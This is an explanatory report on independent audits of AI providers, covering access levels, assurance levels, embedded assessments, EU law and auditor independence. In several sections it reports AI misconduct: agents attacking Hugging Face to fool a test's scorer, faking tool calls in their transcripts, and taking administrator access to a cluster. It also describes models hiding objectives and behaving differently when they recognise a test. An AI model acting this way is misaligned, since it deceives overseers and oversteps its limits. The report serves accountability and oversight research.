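Logs, repeated tests and incident reports are of little use to outsiders until someone independent can examine them. How much access that person needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor needs only an account and a list of test prompts to check whether the imaginary service refuses obvious requests for phishing emails. Test prompts can't show whether staff read every escalated case within a day, so she would need the review records for that.

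### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What she cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How the service answered these requests on these days | Why it answered that way, or how it treats other accounts |
| API without filters | What the model does when no safety classifier checks it | Whether the filters work in the live service |
| Usage logs | How people used the tool and how the safeguards responded | Anything about events that the service didn't record |
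| Weights and internals | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that ordinary prompts don't bring out | What users do with it, or whether the service runs this model |
| Documents | What the provider tested, decided and promised | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | How the work is done in practice, and which records to ask for | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |

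Testing a model without its filters shows how much of a service's protection depends on them. Suppose the live service refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and the model alone refuses 60. The filters then stop 38 of the 40 requests that the model would have answered. If a fault switches the filters off, or a thief copies the weights, the model will answer all 40. An auditor with only the public API could not tell how many of the 98 refusals depended on the filters.

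An auditor reviewing conversation logs should draw the sample herself. If 1 per cent of conversations contain a certain fault, 300 conversations chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the provider picks the 300 and none contains the fault, she can't conclude that the fault is rare, because the provider may have left out the conversations that contain it.

Documents can show how little evidence supports a conclusion. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample, up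 to about 17 per cent of their colleagues might have disagreed.

Interviews are most useful alongside records. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it had internal documents, written answers to its questions and conversations with key employees. At the imaginary service, a reviewer might tell the auditor that the team closes flags without reading them on busy nights. The auditor could then search the log for nights when one person closed 200 flags in a minute.

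### Whether black-box access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can expose failures but gives weak evidence that there are none. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful reply, which usually finds a successful attack much faster than trial and error. The auditor can also train the model briefly on harmful tasks to see whether it lacks an ability or merely refuses to use it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which means access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

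One experiment suggests that wider access helps auditors find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. But four teams are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

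*AuditBench* (2026) found less benefit from access to models' internals. An AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that generated many varied prompts. The models were fairly small, and the agent could query them without limit and without a provider's filters or account bans, whereas an outsider with a normal subscription has much less freedom.

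Access to a model's internals may matter more as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. An auditor with only ordinary API access could not run that check. But for most questions about a released tool, such as who used it and whether the filter was on, an auditor would learn more from the logs than from the weights.

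### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how far the auditor had to trust the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The examples in the last column come from the imaginary service.

| Level | Trust in the company | What the audit covers | Feasible now | Deception that might still succeed |
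|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | A misleading summary of the logs |
| AAL-2 | She relies less on its statements and sees more non-public evidence | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Logs and billing records that staff have falsified to match |
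| AAL-3 | She takes even less for granted | All relevant systems, processes and risks | No | An elaborate deception involving several departments |
| AAL-4 | She can rule out any deception large enough to matter | The same | No | Only trivial ones |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Higher levels require more access, which can include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company uses its computing power. The computing records matter for AAL-4 because an auditor can't rule out deception if the company might be running an undisclosed model on machines she doesn't know about. The technical tests for a substituted model cover only the requests she checks.

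From AAL-2 upwards, the audit covers the whole company, because a conclusion about one part may not hold for the rest. For example, the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 lay outside the model. A company can also cause harm with a model it never releases.

A correct audit finding can become misleading within days if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Suppose an auditor confirmed on 10 November that the imaginary service refused 98 per cent of harmful requests, with model M-14 and a classifier limit of 0.60. That finding would lapse when the provider lowered the limit on Friday. The auditor's finding that reviewers record their reasons could stand until the team or its procedures changed. This approach requires automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, a new review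 after a major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors do

Until recently, companies mostly gave assessors access for a single exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. Both had pledged under a White House accord to work with outside evaluators.

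Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The terms in the table appear in a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations. Two of them described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

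| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
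| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
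| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Two reports, which may explain how redactions affected the conclusions | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI also agreed on two assessments with METR. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

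OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it hard for a worried employee to speak privately.

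Employees' statements are also hard to publish. Apollo can use them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes the same facts independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined. In response to criticism, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo without a definite answer to its main questions.

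Assessors may also have to wait before they publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a way around a safeguard that still works. It makes less sense if the report finds that the company broke its own rules, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. Setting a maximum delay and printing the submission and publication dates in the report would let readers see how long the company took.

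In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could not discuss.

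METR had weaker formal rights in an earlier review, whose publication Anthropic could have vetoed, but Anthropic made no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers had seen far less, so there was probably less for Anthropic to remove. When a company gives an assessor more access, readers may therefore see a smaller share of the evidence.

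Deeper access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Assessors disagree about whether auditors should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine confidential evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own view,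 competitors can copy what works, and everyone can judge the investigators. Her argument is strongest where experts interpret the same evidence differently, as METR and Anthropic did with the early warning threshold. It is weaker for a precise claim, such as that the imaginary service kept its API logs for 30 days, because readers can trust a competent auditor to check that without seeing the logs themselves.

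### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shows what outsiders can do with a large but limited set of records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added.

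METR had recently set out what such an investigation should have, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wanted in general | What it had in this case | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either | No experiments on how the main model would behave in other conditions |
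| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | A detailed reconstruction with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | OpenAI staff answered questions | Corrections to early misunderstandings |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope | No finding on how training produced it |

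With these records, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts also showed that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This replaced the accepted explanation, based on early reports, that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The investigators could not have learned the motive from Hugging Face's server logs, which would show what the agents did but not their reasoning.

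The quality of the findings depended on repeated access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. If they had published after the first visit, their report would have contained this mistake.

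Some of the evidence was unreliable. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. Outside fingerprints can't expose entries that were false from the start. The investigators also had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. They knew its searches had missed some of the fakes. Where they could, they compared the transcripts with outside evidence. For example, Hugging Face reported it had cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts were consistent with that.

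OpenAI chose the period METR investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Platformer noted that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. METR couldn't examine what happened there. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to improve them, and agents' use of message boards during training since May. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits even more frightening than the details of the investigation.

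METR was open about these limits, and OpenAI provided more data than it first offered. But when a company chooses which dates outsiders can examine, it limits which failures they can find. A better agreement would set the questions at the start and let investigators follow the evidence to earlier or later dates, with a public note if the company refused.

### When companies have no choice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a model's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source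 code. A company that refuses access or gives misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to mark its outputs. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The AI Office has sent information requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly within the month. If the Act applies to models that escape during testing, which some lawyers dispute, the Commission could ask about the days that METR had to leave out, but only if OpenAI had kept the records. The public still might not learn much from the answers, because the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

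For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to demand documentation and the data used for training and testing. They will be able to demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other methods. Leaving source code until last makes sense for most audits, because it is among the provider's most sensitive property and reading it is seldom the quickest way to find out how a tool behaves.

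Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets some independent researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated. The researchers must study systemic risks, belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator decides on each request. If the company objects that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, it must propose another way to meet the request.

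These rules apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates all or part of it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But if the Commission designated only the search function, researchers might get data only about requests that used a web search. That data would include the bank email only because the model happened to look up an address.

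### Protecting secrets, users and researchers

Providers reasonably worry that a competitor could learn from a leaked training method, or that a thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. The simplest protection is to keep everything on site and have auditors read documents and run tests on the provider's machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. But a provider can see which files auditors open on its machines, which may warn staff about what the auditors suspect. A log of the auditors' activity that only a separate security team can read would reduce this problem.

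Brundage and colleagues also propose that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The summaries might leave out the most important sentence, so an auditor could select a few documents at random, read them in full on site and compare them with their summaries.

User privacy calls for a different method when the evidence is millions of conversations. In a secure query system, the auditor writes a question as a program, the provider's computers run it, and only the total comes out. To stop an auditor from learning about one person by comparing two totals, the system adds random noise:

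reported count = true count + noise

In a common version, the Laplace mechanism, a setting called ε controls the size of the noise. If each person can change the true count by at most one, and ε is 0.1, any particular answer is at most about 11 per cent more likely with any one person's data than without it. The reported count will be within 30 of the true count 95 per cent of the time.

An error of 30 hardly matters if 12,000 accounts asked for medical advice, but it would hide the gang that used nine accounts to write bank letters. Someone who asked the same question 100 times could average the answers and reduce the error to about three, so the system also has to limit the number of questions. Secure queries therefore suit checks on overall rates. An auditor who needs to examine individual cases still has to read some conversations, with names removed and under supervision.

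Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits in its six days at OpenAI. A start-up with one chatbot can't afford to provide that much, and probably doesn't need to, because an audit of its logs and filters would cover most of what could go wrong. It could also use its supplier's audit of the underlying model, as long as that audit covered the version it uses.

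Providers may also fear that plaintiffs will use an audit report against them, as plaintiffs have used OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account. Complete immunity would remove that fear but would also let a company escape liability for a danger its own auditors had found. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour that would legally protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They warn against a gap in which nobody is liable.

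Independent researchers need this protection most, because they often have no contract. A researcher who asks the imaginary service for 200 scam letters to test its filters looks like a scammer, and the service's investigators might ban her. The company could also sue her for breaking its terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts.

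If researchers have to register their test accounts with the provider, the provider can give those accounts a safer version of the tool. An independent body could hold the register instead and confirm that an account belongs to a researcher only after the provider has banned it. A fraudster might register too, so the body would have to check applicants and set limits on what they could test. Registration should not excuse anyone who sends out scam letters they generated with the tool.

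Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Software companies have long accepted reports of security flaws, but many of their programmes exclude problems such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for standard flaw reports, programmes that cover more than security, and a central body that passes reports to every affected provider. The central body would save time because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A good report would give the version, the full prompt, the time and the number of attempts. A report that a chatbot wrote a fake bank letter in 14 of 50 attempts is much easier to check than a screenshot of one success.

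### Auditors whom the company chooses

An auditor that needs a company's money or permission has a reason to soften its findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR's standard policy is not to accept payment for such assessments, although both use computing resources that the company provides. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude organisations that hold shares in Anthropic. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still approves which Transluce employees may take part and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refused.

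METR is a charity that refuses payment, but it acknowledged in its report on Hugging Face that it still depends on good relationships with companies. It was aware that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected how it drafted and redacted the report, although it stands by its conclusions.

Strong evidence from pollution auditing indicates that how auditors are chosen affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from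 a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

AI audits are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, because two good auditors may judge the same model differently. Far fewer organisations can also do them, so random assignment might give a company the same auditor every second year. But the central fund would work for AI, and companies could pay into it in proportion to their revenue. The Digital Services Act takes a milder approach to the yearly audits of very large platforms. The platforms pay, but the fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can't serve for more than ten consecutive years or sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit.

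Brundage and colleagues recommend similar limits, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that keep a company from shopping around for the most lenient terms. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could adopt the most useful part of the Gujarat experiment by giving a second team the same access and having it repeat a random share of the first team's tests.
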